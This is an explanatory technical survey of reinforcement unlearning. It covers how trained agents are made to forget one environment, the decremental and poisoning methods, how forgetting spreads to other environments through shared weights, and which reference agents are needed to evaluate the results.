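# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning agent still generalises after unlearning

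## What it means for an agent to forget an environment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Reinforcement unlearning comes afterwards. It changes a trained agent so that the agent loses what it learned from one particular source, usually one of the environments in which it trained. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, introduced the idea together with two methods for doing it, and the NDSS security conference published the work in 2025. (The phrase has a second use: in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning is the tool that makes a language model forget.)

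The usual motive for unlearning is privacy. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, but deleting a file achieves little if the data still influences a trained system. Ye and colleagues give the example of a navigation agent that learns the locations of restricted areas from the street photographs it trains on. They also describe a recommendation system, where each customer's history amounts to a separate environment.

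In both cases the owner wants the agent to forget one environment and keep working in all others, including environments it has never seen. Any test of this depends on what counts as forgetting, which researchers disagree about.

### Environments, policies and Q-values

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that determines which state follows an action, and a reward function. One example is a three-by-three grid in which the agent starts in the bottom left corner, the target is in the top right corner, and an obstacle fills the centre. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The reward is −5 for walking into the obstacle, 10 for reaching the target, and −1 for any other move, including a move into the outer wall. The agent stays where it is if it walks into the obstacle or the wall, and the run ends when it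 reaches the target.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The rewards along the trajectory add up to the return, though many papers call this sum the "reward". The shortest route here takes four moves, three with a reward of −1 and a last one with a reward of 10, so the best possible return is 7. Training usually multiplies later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the same route has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58.

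The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. For the best policy, Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where s′ is the next state. Consider the cell directly below the obstacle. Moving right leads round the obstacle and is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Moving down into the wall wastes a step and is worth 4.6. Moving left, back to the start, is worth 3.1, and moving up into the obstacle is worth 0.6. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value goes right.

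In larger problems, a neural network takes the state as input and estimates a Q-value for each action. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation above. If the agent has to handle many layouts, the input must also include some information about the layout. In the grid world of Ye and colleagues, the network receives a vector of ten numbers describing relevant features of the environment.

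Each layout is a separate environment. Move the obstacle or the target and the transitions or rewards change, although the cells and the four actions stay the same. An unlearning request names one of the environments in which the original agent trained, and this divides all environments into three groups:

- The forgotten environment is the one that the request names.
- The retained environments are the other training environments, where performance is meant to stay as it was.
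- The unseen environments played no part in training or in unlearning.

The main grid-world experiment of Ye and colleagues uses twenty training environments of ten by ten cells. A program placed the obstacles at random, and the researchers manually removed any layout in which obstacles completely enclosed a cell. The agent must forget Environment 1 and retain Environments 2 to 20. A separate test, described in a later section, adds five unseen environments.

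### Two definitions of forgetting

Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as "performing deterioratively in that environment". They appeal to common sense: someone who knows a place well finds things in it quickly, and someone who has forgotten the place does not. Formally, π is the original policy, π′ the policy after unlearning, and $S_u$ the set of states in the forgotten environment. The unlearned policy should satisfy two aims:

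$$\min_{\pi'} \lVert Q_{\pi'}(s) \rVert_\infty \ \text{ for } s \in S_u, \qquad \min_{\pi'} \lVert Q_{\pi'}(s) - Q_{\pi}(s) \rVert_\infty \ \text{ for } s \notin S_u.$$

The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ stands for the largest absolute value in a list, here the Q-values for the available actions. The first aim is to make these values small in the forgotten environment, and the second is to keep them unchanged elsewhere. The formal set-up gives every environment the same set of states, so taken literally, there are no states outside $S_u$. In practice, "outside" has to mean the states that the agent meets in the retained environments.

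The usual definition in machine unlearning is different. It asks for an agent like the one that training would have produced without the data. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, state a strict version for an agent that learns from a stream of users. Let A be the learning algorithm, $z_1, \dots, z_T$ the users, and U the unlearning algorithm. If user $z_t$ asks for deletion, and z′ is a neutral stand-in, exact unlearning requires

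$$U(A(z_1,\dots,z_T), z_t, z') \overset{D}{=} A(z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}, z', z_{t+1},\dots,z_T).$$

The D above the equals sign means equality in distribution. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data rarely give the same agent. Every possible outcome must therefore be exactly as probable after unlearning as after training without the user. Nguyen-Tang and Arora construct a learner that meets this standard for problems small enough to write out in tables, with far less expected computation than retraining. Their request is narrower than that of Ye and colleagues, since it removes one user's episode within a single environment and leaves the environment in place.

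A looser version compares only actions. In *Selective Amnesia*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) require the unlearned policy to choose the same actions as a policy trained from scratch without the removed information, which in their case is one component of the agent's observation. In one example, an agent in a three-by-three grid can detour for a token worth 2 points before heading for the exit, and a flag in its observation records whether it has the token. After they removed the flag from a trained agent, its table of Q-values matched that of an agent trained without the flag, and the two agreed on every action. In a cliff-walking task, where a similar flag recorded a visit to a waypoint, agreement averaged 85.76% across ten trained policies.

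An agent can count as having forgotten an environment under one definition but not the other. Suppose an agent has trained in nineteen mazes and does well in a twentieth. It behaves as the usual definition says an agent should after forgetting the twentieth maze, because it never trained there, but Ye and colleagues would say it hasn't forgotten that maze, because it does well there. They openly accept this conflict, and in their experiments they count their own retrained agent as a failure to unlearn because it did well in the environment it was supposed to forget.

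Ye and colleagues base their case for the stricter demand on a threat they call environment inference, in which an outsider watches the agent act and infers the layout that would make its behaviour sensible. Purposeful movement reveals a layout whether or not the agent trained in it. To measure how much an outsider could infer, they ran a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and mutates candidate transition functions and keeps those whose best policy most resembles the observed one. In an aircraft-landing task, the search recovered about 50% of the environment before the agent unlearned it and about 20% afterwards. They concede that the attack is not strong and use it only to show the change.

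This is a reasonable argument for poor performance as a privacy measure, but it is less convincing as an account of forgetting. A person who has forgotten a city is as slow as a newcomer but still walks round buildings. Ye and colleagues formally aim for the smallest possible values, with no floor at a newcomer's level of performance, so an agent that walks into every obstacle would satisfy their aim better than one that explores sensibly without a map. Their definition does not distinguish knowledge of the layout from the general skill of getting about.

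Ye and colleagues say that the right definition depends on the application. If a customer of a recommendation service withdraws consent, for example, the usual definition requires the system to treat that customer like a new one and suggest whatever suits people in general. Under the performance definition, the system should make bad suggestions. The usual definition seems closer to what most customers would want, but the performance definition might suit a building owner who does not want a robot to reveal the floor plan.

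### The decremental method

The first of the two methods, decremental reinforcement learning, lowers the agent's performance in the forgotten environment directly. It has two steps.

The agent first explores the forgotten environment with a random policy, which picks each available action with equal probability. After m steps, this yields m records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy is random because a trained agent would walk straight to the target and leave most of the environment out of the records.

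The second step fine-tunes the original agent on these records. Fine-tuning means further training that starts from the existing network and not from a blank one. It minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s)\rVert_\infty\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \nsim S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s) - Q_{\pi}(s)\rVert_\infty\big].$$

The first term is the largest absolute Q-value in each state of the forgotten environment, averaged over those states. Reducing it moves all the values in a state towards zero, and when they are all near zero, their order tells us little. In the cell below the obstacle, the values were 6.2 for right, 4.6 for down, 3.1 for left and 0.6 for up, so this cell contributes 6.2. Suppose fine-tuning changes them to 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, in the same order. The contribution falls to 0.4, and the agent now walks into the obstacle because up has the highest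 value.

However, a low first term does not guarantee this. If fine-tuning divided every value by ten, the contribution would fall to 0.62 and the agent would still turn right. The sign of the rewards also matters. Returns in the grid world of Ye and colleagues are typically negative, so a value near zero is higher than the true value, and the term flattens the agent's estimates without making them pessimistic. Checking whether the agent has become worse therefore requires running it.

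The second term penalises any change in Q-values outside the forgotten environment. Computing it over every such state is not feasible, so Ye and colleagues apply the penalty to a fixed set of states drawn uniformly from the retained environments. The two terms have equal weight. Neither term includes unseen environments, so the agent keeps its skill there only if protecting the retained states happens to preserve it.

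### The poisoning method

The second method changes the environment and keeps the agent's learning rule the same. The agent's owner alters the environment to be forgotten, lets the agent adapt to the altered version, and relies on the new behaviour failing in the original. In the small grid, the owner could move the target to the bottom right corner. The agent would learn to go right twice and stop, which in the original layout would leave it in an empty corner.

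Choosing good alterations is itself a learning problem, and Ye and colleagues give it to a second learner, the poisoner. The poisoner's state is the agent's current policy, and its action is a change to the transition function, so that after a given move the agent observes a false next state in place of the true one. In a grid this can mean added or removed obstacles or a new position for the target. Each round, or poisoning epoch, runs as follows:

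1. The poisoner picks an alteration. Most of the time it takes the one with the highest estimated value, and with a small probability it tries another at random.
2. The agent learns a new policy in the altered environment, with any standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. The poisoner receives a reward and updates its strategy, and the next round begins from the agent's new policy.

The reward in round i is

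$$\mathcal{R}_i = \lambda_1\, \Delta\big(\pi_i(s_i)\,\|\,\pi'(s_i)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{s \notin S_u} \sum_a \pi_i(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Δ measures how much the update changes the agent's action probabilities in the forgotten environment. The second part adds up the rewards the policy earns in the retained environments, again over a sample of states. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two parts. The result is the agent's policy after a fixed number of rounds.

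The poisoning method protects the retained environments less directly than the decremental method, which penalises each update of the agent for changes elsewhere. In the poisoning method, the agent trains only in the altered environment. The only check on damage elsewhere is that the poisoner receives a lower reward and may choose differently in the next round. In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues describe poisoning as more effective but say it needs more computation. Both methods use only about a tenth of the experience samples that retraining needs.

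### What the experiments found

In the grid world, the decremental method made the agent perform much worse in the forgotten environment. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the number of steps to the target rose from 19.34 to 55.8, and the return fell from −44 to −273.5. Ye and colleagues report comparable results in three other tasks, which are landing an aircraft, acting in a simulated household (virtual home), and collecting keys in a three-dimensional maze (maze explorer). The last column of the table gives the mean over all retained environments.

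| Task | Method | Steps, forgotten environment | Return, forgotten environment | Mean steps, retained environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Decremental | 19.34 → 55.8 | −44 → −273.5 | 20.2 → 21.8 |
| Aircraft landing | Decremental | 10.72 → 36.9 | 50 → −115 | 10.8 → 12.2 |
| Virtual home | Poisoning | 26.34 → 55.6 | 92.88 → 6.48 | 27.6 → 28.9 |
| Maze explorer | Poisoning | 35.2 → 77.3 | 88 → 21.2 | 35.9 → 37.0 |

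The forgetting is selective. After unlearning, the agent takes roughly two or three times as many steps in the forgotten environment, while its average in the retained environments changes by a step or two. Ye and colleagues also compare the agent's route before and after unlearning by measuring the share of its original state–action pairs that recur. In the grid world, this share is 35% in the forgotten environment and between 70% and 95% in the retained ones.

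Performance varied across the retained environments in ways the averages do not show. In the grid world, the agent took more steps after unlearning in sixteen of the nineteen retained environments. Most of these changes were small, but in Environments 18 and 19 the steps rose from about 19.5 to 26.7 and the return fell from about −45 to −110.9. The agent took fewer steps in the other three, including Environment 17, where the original agent was unusually poor and steps fell from 25.78 to 22.34. Under the poisoning method, performance in Environments 18 and 19 barely changed.

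Ye and colleagues also tried both methods on film recommendation, using the MovieLens collection of film ratings. Each user is an environment, and the state consists of the films the user has watched and the ratings they gave. The measure is recommendation accuracy, which under the performance definition should fall for the forgotten user and hold steady for the remaining users. This task is closer to a real deletion request than a maze is. General rules also matter a good deal here, because accurate recommendations for one user depend heavily on patterns of taste shared with many others.

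### Requests that name trajectories

An agent can also be asked to forget something smaller than an environment. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and has no access to the environment during training. In this setting, the request is to forget a subset of those trajectories. Hospitals might train a treatment adviser this way because they cannot experiment on patients. The poisoning method cannot work here because there is no live environment to alter.

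The TrajDeleter method has two phases. The forgetting phase lowers the agent's Q-values in the states of the named trajectories and raises them in the states of the remaining ones. The second phase, convergence training, pulls the Q-values on the remaining data back towards those of the original agent. In some tasks, returns are much lower without this second phase. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average return was about 1,300 points lower, where original agents score roughly 2,500 to 3,600. The whole procedure takes 10,000 training steps, or a little over three minutes, while retraining takes a million steps, or more than three hours.

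Gong and colleagues use both definitions of forgetting. Their formal goal is the usual one, an agent that behaves as if it had trained without the named trajectories. They then follow Ye and colleagues in interpreting forgetting as worse performance in the states of those trajectories, which is what their forgetting phase optimises. In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) define forgetting a third way, for agents built on language models. Their agent has to stop reproducing a particular sequence of actions, such as a household routine with a covert extra step, but must still complete the task by some other route, so poor performance on the task would count as a failure.

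TrajDeleter measures retained performance as the average return over 100 test runs in the simulated robot task that supplied the agent's training data, which is Hopper, Half-Cheetah or Walker2D. On average, the unlearned agents came within 2.2%, 0.9% and 1.6% of retrained agents in the three tasks. These losses are small, but each agent is tested only in the environment it was trained in, so unlearning could remove a rule it needs elsewhere without affecting these figures.

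## How forgetting one environment can damage rules used in others

Ye and colleagues use one network for all twenty grid-world layouts. It has ten inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and four outputs, with about 2,900 adjustable weights in total. If the agent has learned a general rule, such as going round obstacles by a short path, it applies that rule with the same weights in every layout, including layouts it has never seen. An update aimed at one layout can therefore weaken the rule everywhere. This is called over-unlearning, a loss of performance outside the forgotten environment that the unlearning itself caused.

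### How an update spreads

Training changes weights, and each weight affects the output for many observations. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call the side effect churn: after an update on one batch of data, the network's output also changes for states outside the batch. For a small update on state s and action a, the Q-value of another state s̄ and action ā changes by roughly

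$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \alpha\,\big[\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\big]\,\delta(s,a).$$

Here α is the step size and δ is the error that the update corrects. The gradient ∇Q lists how strongly a Q-value responds to each weight. The product in brackets is large when two Q-values depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they share no weights. The same formula applies to unlearning, with the slope of the unlearning loss in place of δ.

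Suppose a much simpler agent computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of two inputs. One input is 1 when there is an obstacle directly above the agent, and the other is 1 only in the forgotten layout. Below an obstacle, the gradient of a Q-value with respect to its weights is (1, 1) in the forgotten layout and (1, 0) in any other. The dot product of (1, 1) with itself is 2, and its dot product with (1, 0) is 1, so each update that changes this Q-value in the forgotten layout also changes it by half that amount in the others.

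In the small grid from the previous section, fine-tuning moved the values below the obstacle from 6.2 to 0.2 for right, 4.6 to 0.1 for down, 3.1 to 0.3 for left and 0.6 to 0.4 for up, and the agent walked into the obstacle. If half of each change carries over to another layout, the values there become 3.2, 2.35, 1.7 and 0.5. The agent still turns right, but the lead of right over down shrinks from 1.6 to 0.85. The carry-over has to reach about 97% before this agent walks into obstacles in other layouts too. A real agent may be more fragile, because changes from many states add up and the best action often leads by much less than 1.6.

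Churn is large even in ordinary training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) documents it in two very different agents for Atari games, at every stage of training and even after performance has levelled off. Tang and Berseth recount that in one type of agent, a single update changes the preferred action in about 10% of the stored states. Ordinary training can repair such changes because later updates train on the same states again. Unlearning is a brief period of fine-tuning that never trains on the unseen environments, so changes there may go unrepaired.

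Tang and Berseth reduce churn by penalising changes in the output on a separate batch of states. The second term of the decremental method, which penalises changes in Q-values on states from retained environments, works in much the same way. In the two-input agent, it would keep the obstacle weight fixed, so only the weight for the forgotten layout would change. The agent would then forget that layout and behave as before in the others. This works only if the input distinguishes the layouts.

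### The conflict inside the loss

Two layouts can produce the same observation, for instance if the input describes only the cells around the agent. The network must then give the same Q-values in both, and the two terms of the decremental loss pull those values in opposite directions.

Take one observation that occurs in both the forgotten environment and a retained one, and one action whose old value is 10. With q as the new value, the loss is

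$$|q| + |q-10|.$$

The first and second terms are 10 and 0 at q = 10, 4 and 6 at q = 4, and 0 and 10 at q = 0. The loss is 10 for every q from 0 to 10 and higher outside that range, so keeping the old value gives the same loss as erasing it.

In practice, sampling breaks the tie, because each term is an average over its own set of states and an observation counts in proportion to how often it appears in that set. Suppose an observation makes up 4% of the records from the forgotten environment and 1% of the sample from the retained ones. Its contribution is 0.04|q| + 0.01|q − 10|, which is lowest at q = 0, so the agent loses the old value of 10. If the shares are reversed, the lowest point is q = 10 and the agent keeps the old value. These absolute penalties do not settle on a value in between, whereas squared penalties with the original shares would settle at q = 2. Whether a rule survives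 can therefore depend on how long a random walk happened to stay beside an obstacle.

The tie also extends to whole sets of actions, because each term depends only on the largest number in a list. The original agent, with the old values of 6.2, 4.6, 3.1 and 0.6, has a loss of 6.2 + 0. An agent that values all four actions at 3.1 has the same loss, 3.1 + 3.1, even though it has no preference among them and the original agent goes round the obstacle.

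Negative values make the damage worse, particularly for obstacle avoidance. Suppose going round an obstacle has a value of −20 and walking into it has a value of −26. The largest absolute value is 26, so the first term starts by raising the value of the bad action until it reaches −20. The agent therefore first loses the difference in value between hitting the obstacle and avoiding it. This follows from the formula and nobody has measured it, but returns in the grid world of Ye and colleagues are typically negative, so the case is plausible.

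### Over-unlearning under the decremental method

Ye and colleagues accept that the decremental method may over-unlearn. They argue that the environments have much in common, so a deliberate loss of skill in one can extend to the others. They add that the new agent is identical to the original when fine-tuning starts, so the second term is zero and does not limit changes until some values have already shifted. This delay is probably short for the states in the retained sample, since the gradient of an absolute difference has its full size as soon as the difference is above zero.

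Unlearning is more likely to damage the agent's behaviour in unseen environments because the second term does not directly constrain it there. The term can still help indirectly, because protection spreads through shared weights just as damage does. The agent should perform well in an unseen environment that mostly resembles the sampled states, but its performance is at greater risk in one that closely resembles the forgotten environment.

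The clearest sign of over-unlearning in the main experiment comes from Environments 18 and 19, where poisoning left steps and rewards almost unchanged but the decremental method did not. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the decremental method can over-unlearn to some extent. They do not report how closely these two layouts resemble Environment 1, so it is unclear whether similarity made them vulnerable.

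Ye and colleagues also consider and reject a simpler method, in which the owner reverses the sign of every reward in the forgotten environment and lets the agent learn from the reversed rewards. They object that this would disrupt the whole reward structure behind the agent's decisions and could cause unintended behaviour in every environment.

In the small grid, reversing the rewards does more harm in other layouts than shrinking the learned values towards zero, because it teaches the opposite of the rule instead of weakening it. With the signs reversed, walking into the obstacle earns 5 points, any other ordinary move earns 1, and reaching the target loses 10 points. The best policy is to walk into the obstacle for ever, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Below the obstacle, moving up is now worth 50, down 46, and left and right 42.4 each. If half of each change carries over to another layout,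 up and down there both end at 25.3 and right at 24.3, so the agent stops going round the obstacle. When fine-tuning only shrank the values towards zero, the same half-strength carry-over left the agent's choice unchanged.

### Does poisoning avoid the problem?

Ye and colleagues argue that the poisoning method inherently avoids over-unlearning, because the agent gains new knowledge in an altered environment and does not deliberately lose any. They also conclude that the method does not cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. They say the main cause of catastrophic forgetting is a shift in the distribution of inputs, and they see no such shift here because poisoning changes only the transition function and leaves the states, actions and rewards as they were.

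This argument confuses the set of possible states with how often the agent meets each one. Transitions determine where the agent goes, and the formula for the state distribution in *Reinforcement Unlearning* itself contains the transition function. A later work by much the same team, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Duplication*, bounds the effect. If T and T′ are two transition functions and d and d′ the resulting discounted state distributions under the same policy π, then

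$$\lVert d' - d\rVert_1 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\,\lVert T'^{\pi}(\cdot|s) - T^{\pi}(\cdot|s)\rVert_1.$$

With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the average difference in transitions by 9. If the poisoner completely redirects the agent in a tenth of the states it visits, that average difference is 0.2 and the bound is 1.8. The largest possible distance between two distributions is 2, so the bound allows a large shift but does not prove that one will occur.

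Poisoning also narrows the training data, since the original agent learned from twenty layouts and now practises in only one. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case with simulated parking. Agents first learned to park in perpendicular bays, and after 500,000 steps the task changed to bays at 25 degrees. With two of the three learning algorithms, PPO and Drama, success in perpendicular parking dropped drastically as success in the new task rose. The third, SAC, kept the old skill as long as enough old samples remained in its store of past experience. As a precaution, an owner who uses poisoning could also mix in stored experience from the retained environments.

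Other work also suggests that the boundary between "same" and "different" environments is unclear. *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022) points out that exploration changes the mix of observations during Q-learning even when the environment stays the same. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that learning in one context of a game can interfere with another, and concluded that the usual idea of a separate task may be misleading.

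A network can forget a task even when its inputs stay the same. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on pictures that each contain two handwritten digits. The classifier first had to name the top digit and later the bottom one. Although the pictures did not change, a network with a single output layer forgot the first task almost completely, despite two established methods against forgetting. Giving each task its own output layer solved the problem. Kessler and colleagues describe an equivalent conflict for an agent that starts from the same observation in two tasks but has to reach different goals. Poisoning creates this kind of conflict whenever it moves the target without changing what the agent observes.

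False transitions can teach the agent a false rule. Suppose going round a long obstacle takes twelve moves and is worth −3.7 under the small grid's rewards. An agent that walks into the obstacle loses 5 points and stays where it was, so that move is worth −8.4. If a false transition instead carries the agent through the obstacle to a cell three moves from the target, where the value is 6.2, walking into the obstacle becomes worth −5 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 0.6, and the agent learns to do that instead of going round. If obstacles look the same in unseen environments, the agent will try to walk through those as well.

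The poisoner's reward discourages alterations that do damage in the retained environments, but a false rule that causes trouble only in unseen environments does not lower that reward.

In the grid world, poisoning did better in Environments 18 and 19. But in film recommendation, the average reward for the remaining users fell from 39.9 to 37.17 under poisoning and to 38.82 under the decremental method, although poisoning preserved accuracy slightly better. In aircraft landing, the number of collisions tripled under both methods. Poisoning may well do less damage in many cases, but the reason Ye and colleagues give does not show that it necessarily does.

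### Forgetting a near-copy

*Data Duplication* tests more directly whether damage spreads to similar environments. Ye and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to harm an agent's performance in one training environment, called the victim. The attacker adds a copy of the victim to the training set and later asks the owner to make the agent forget the copy. The victim stays in the training set, and the owner does not want to change the agent's behaviour there.

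An exact copy is easy to detect, so the attacker trains a generator to produce a near-copy. The generator keeps the states and actions the same and changes the transitions as much as it can while the trained agent still earns a similar total reward. In a grid world, it alters individual cells. The table shows average rewards for an agent trained with deep Q-learning.

| Agent | Remaining environments | Forgotten copy | Victim | New test environment |
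|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.91 | 53.42 | 53.55 | 48.35 |
| Retrained | 52.45 | 52.05 | 51.53 | 44.13 |
| Decremental, exact copy | 52.72 | 41.38 | 42.21 | 43.36 |
| Decremental, near-copy | 53.66 | 43.62 | 47.55 | 43.16 |
| Poisoning, exact copy | 52.63 | 40.25 | 41.45 | 44.95 |
| Poisoning, near-copy | 53.51 | 42.14 | 48.67 | 45.32 |

After the agent forgot the near-copy, its reward in the victim environment fell by 6.0 points under the decremental method and by 4.9 under poisoning, which is 61% and 43% of the loss in the near-copy itself. Its average reward across the remaining environments fell by only 0.25 and 0.4 points, so an owner who checked only that average would have missed the damage.

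The study reports no measure of spread, but the exact copies give a rough idea of the noise. An agent should earn the same reward in two identical environments, but here the rewards differ by 0.8 and 1.2 points. The losses in the victim environment are several times larger. The pattern also holds when the agent forgets two environments. The decremental method then barely changed the average reward over the remaining environments (53.24 to 53.21) but reduced the reward in the victim environment from 52.88 to 48.56. With another learning algorithm, DDPG, the losses from a near-copy were smaller: 2.3 points for the decremental method and 2.8 for poisoning.

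These results are evidence against the claim that poisoning inherently avoids over-unlearning. They also show that keeping an environment in the training set does not guarantee that it is protected. An unseen environment that is equally similar to the forgotten one does not even have the benefit of being trained on, so there is little reason to expect the agent's performance there to hold up better.

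The figures for the new test environment are harder to interpret because retraining itself lowered the reward there by 4.2 points. With near-copies, the decremental method lowered it by 5.2 points and poisoning by 3.0. The decremental method therefore reduced the reward by only about one point more than retraining did, and the poisoned agent did better than the retrained one.

Similarity may not always be a reliable guide to damage. In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained agents on one task and then on another of varying similarity. Each task was to reach a goal in a network of connected points. Forgetting varied widely, and similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. However, the agents' Q-values were stored in a table, where updating one entry does not change the others, so damage could not spread through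 shared weights as it can in neural networks. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against that mechanism, but it is a reason to measure damage rather than infer it from similarity alone.

### Retain–forget entanglement

Researchers have studied the same problem in more detail in image and text classifiers. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retained data into an adjacent set, closely related to what the model must forget, and a remote set, which is not. Its experiments involve only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples and take no actions in an environment.

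In one experiment, a classifier sorts images from 100 subclasses into 20 broader classes and must forget the subclass "aquarium fish". The adjacent set contains the four other kinds of fish, and the remote set contains the remaining 95 subclasses. The classifier should stop answering "fish" for aquarium fish but still give that answer for the other four kinds. Similarly, an agent might have to stop taking a detour in one maze but still take it in a similar one. The table gives accuracy on test images, in per cent, before unlearning and after each of several unlearning methods.

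| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90.00 | 80.00 | 85.33 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.00 | 59.00 | 80.57 |
| SCRUB | 7.00 | 54.75 | 75.42 |
| GDR | 8.67 | 22.33 | 79.93 |
| DELETE | 0.67 | 2.83 | 82.09 |
| Two-stage method of Cheng and colleagues | 2.33 | 78.17 | 81.10 |

DELETE makes the classifier forget aquarium fish almost completely, but the classifier can then hardly recognise other fish either. Accuracy averaged over all 99 retained subclasses falls only from 85.1% to 78.9%, which barely reflects the damage to the other fish subclasses.

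The method of Cheng and colleagues avoids most of this damage by working in two stages. The first stage increases the error on the forget set while holding the error on the remote set at its original level. A penalty enforces this constraint and grows as long as the classifier violates it. This stage leaves out the adjacent set because its gradients conflict with those of the forget set.

The second stage repairs performance on the adjacent set. It computes the weight change that would most reduce the error there, then removes any part that would affect the average error on the forget set or the remote set. For small steps, those two averages stay almost constant while the error on the adjacent set falls.

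Holding an average constant turned out to be insufficient. The classifier began to recognise some of the forgotten images again and balanced this with larger errors on others. For example, errors of 5 and 5 have the same average as errors of 0 and 10, but in the second case the classifier has recovered one image. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the distribution of errors, using the Wasserstein-2 distance. They sort the N old errors a and the N new errors b by size and compute

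$$W_2 = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In the example this distance is 5, although the average has not changed. Without the penalty, accuracy on the training images of aquarium fish recovered to 18.87%, while with the penalty it was 0%. The penalty also lowered accuracy on test images of other fish from 87% to 78.17%.

The method protected adjacent data better on some datasets than on others. On celebrity photographs, it reduced test accuracy on the forget set from 81.37% to 25.48%, but accuracy on the adjacent set also dropped, from 89.93% to 75.05%. On sentences about LGBTQ people, where the model had to unlearn toxic examples mislabelled as normal, accuracy on the non-toxic sentences fell from 95.48% to 85.86%.

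The owner of a reinforcement-learning agent could adopt the division into adjacent and remote sets immediately, by reporting results for the retained environments closest to the forgotten one separately from the rest. The repair stage is harder to transfer because an agent's mistake changes which states it meets next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. The repair also needs data from the adjacent set, so the environments that supply it no longer count as unseen.

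## What to compare the unlearned agent with

Suppose an agent averaged 20 steps in a set of unseen mazes before unlearning and averages 24 afterwards. Unlearning may have damaged a general rule, or the extra training involved may have changed the agent's behaviour, as any extra training can. An agent that had never trained in the forgotten maze might also need 24 steps. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to run several reference agents through the same mazes from the same starting positions.

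### Four reference agents

Subtracting the original agent's return from the unlearned agent's return in each environment gives the total effect of the unlearning procedure, but doesn't show what caused it.

This comparison also cannot distinguish an agent that has forgotten the right thing from one that is broken. TrajAuditor, which Gong and colleagues use to check their own method, TrajDeleter, has this weakness. It fine-tunes the original agent into several "shadow" agents, which have all seen the trajectories in question, and compares their estimated returns along those trajectories with the unlearned agent's. Low similarity counts as successful forgetting. By this measure, TrajDeleter removed 92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5% of the targeted trajectories in its three tasks, but an agent with scrambled weights would presumably pass too.

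The retrained agent learns from scratch with the same algorithm and every training environment except the forgotten one, so it shows the effect of losing the data alone. If it also does worse in unseen environments, that part of the decline comes from having less to learn from, not from over-unlearning. Retraining takes a modest amount of time in a small test problem, though the usual objection is that unlearning is meant to avoid it. Ye and colleagues report 199 seconds for retraining in the grid world, against 19 for the decremental method and 20 for poisoning.

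A random policy provides a floor. In the three-by-three grid from the first section, it takes 32 steps on average and earns −37, while the best policy takes 4 steps and earns 7. Ye and colleagues also ran a random agent, which they describe as having forgotten everything. It took several thousand steps to finish a task, and they left it out of their figures because it would have made the other results hard to read.

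That omission affects how to interpret their results. They describe the unlearned agent's behaviour in the forgotten environment as random, but in the grid world it took 55.8 steps, up from 19.34 before unlearning. Even if a random agent needed only 2,000 steps, unlearning would have closed less than 2% of the gap between the original agent and the random one. This is mildly reassuring about general rules, because an agent that had lost them altogether should be much closer to a random walk. An agent can also do worse than random, for example by walking into the same obstacle for ever and never reaching the goal.

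The last reference is the original agent after an equal amount of extra training without any forgetting. It shows how much of the change comes from the training itself. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where ordinary training helped about as much as an edit. A robot arm had learned to place a cup from human demonstrations, some of which taught it to knock the cup over. With one type of policy, the original succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and an edited version in 17. After the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the good demonstrations, the original succeeded in 18.

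The control can also reveal faulty settings. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, fine-tuning on the retained data should have changed almost nothing. The error on that data rose by only 0.07% at a small step size, but by 12.3% at ten times that size. Li and colleagues discarded a series of unlearning runs that had used the larger step.

For the decremental method, the control should train on the retained environments with the ordinary Q-learning loss, for the same number of updates and at the same step size. Dropping only the forgetting term would leave the agent unchanged, because the remaining term penalises differences from the original agent and the two agents start out identical. For poisoning, it is worthwhile to add a second control that trains in the forgotten environment without any alterations. If its performance falls in other environments, the cause is training in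 a single layout, not the false transitions.

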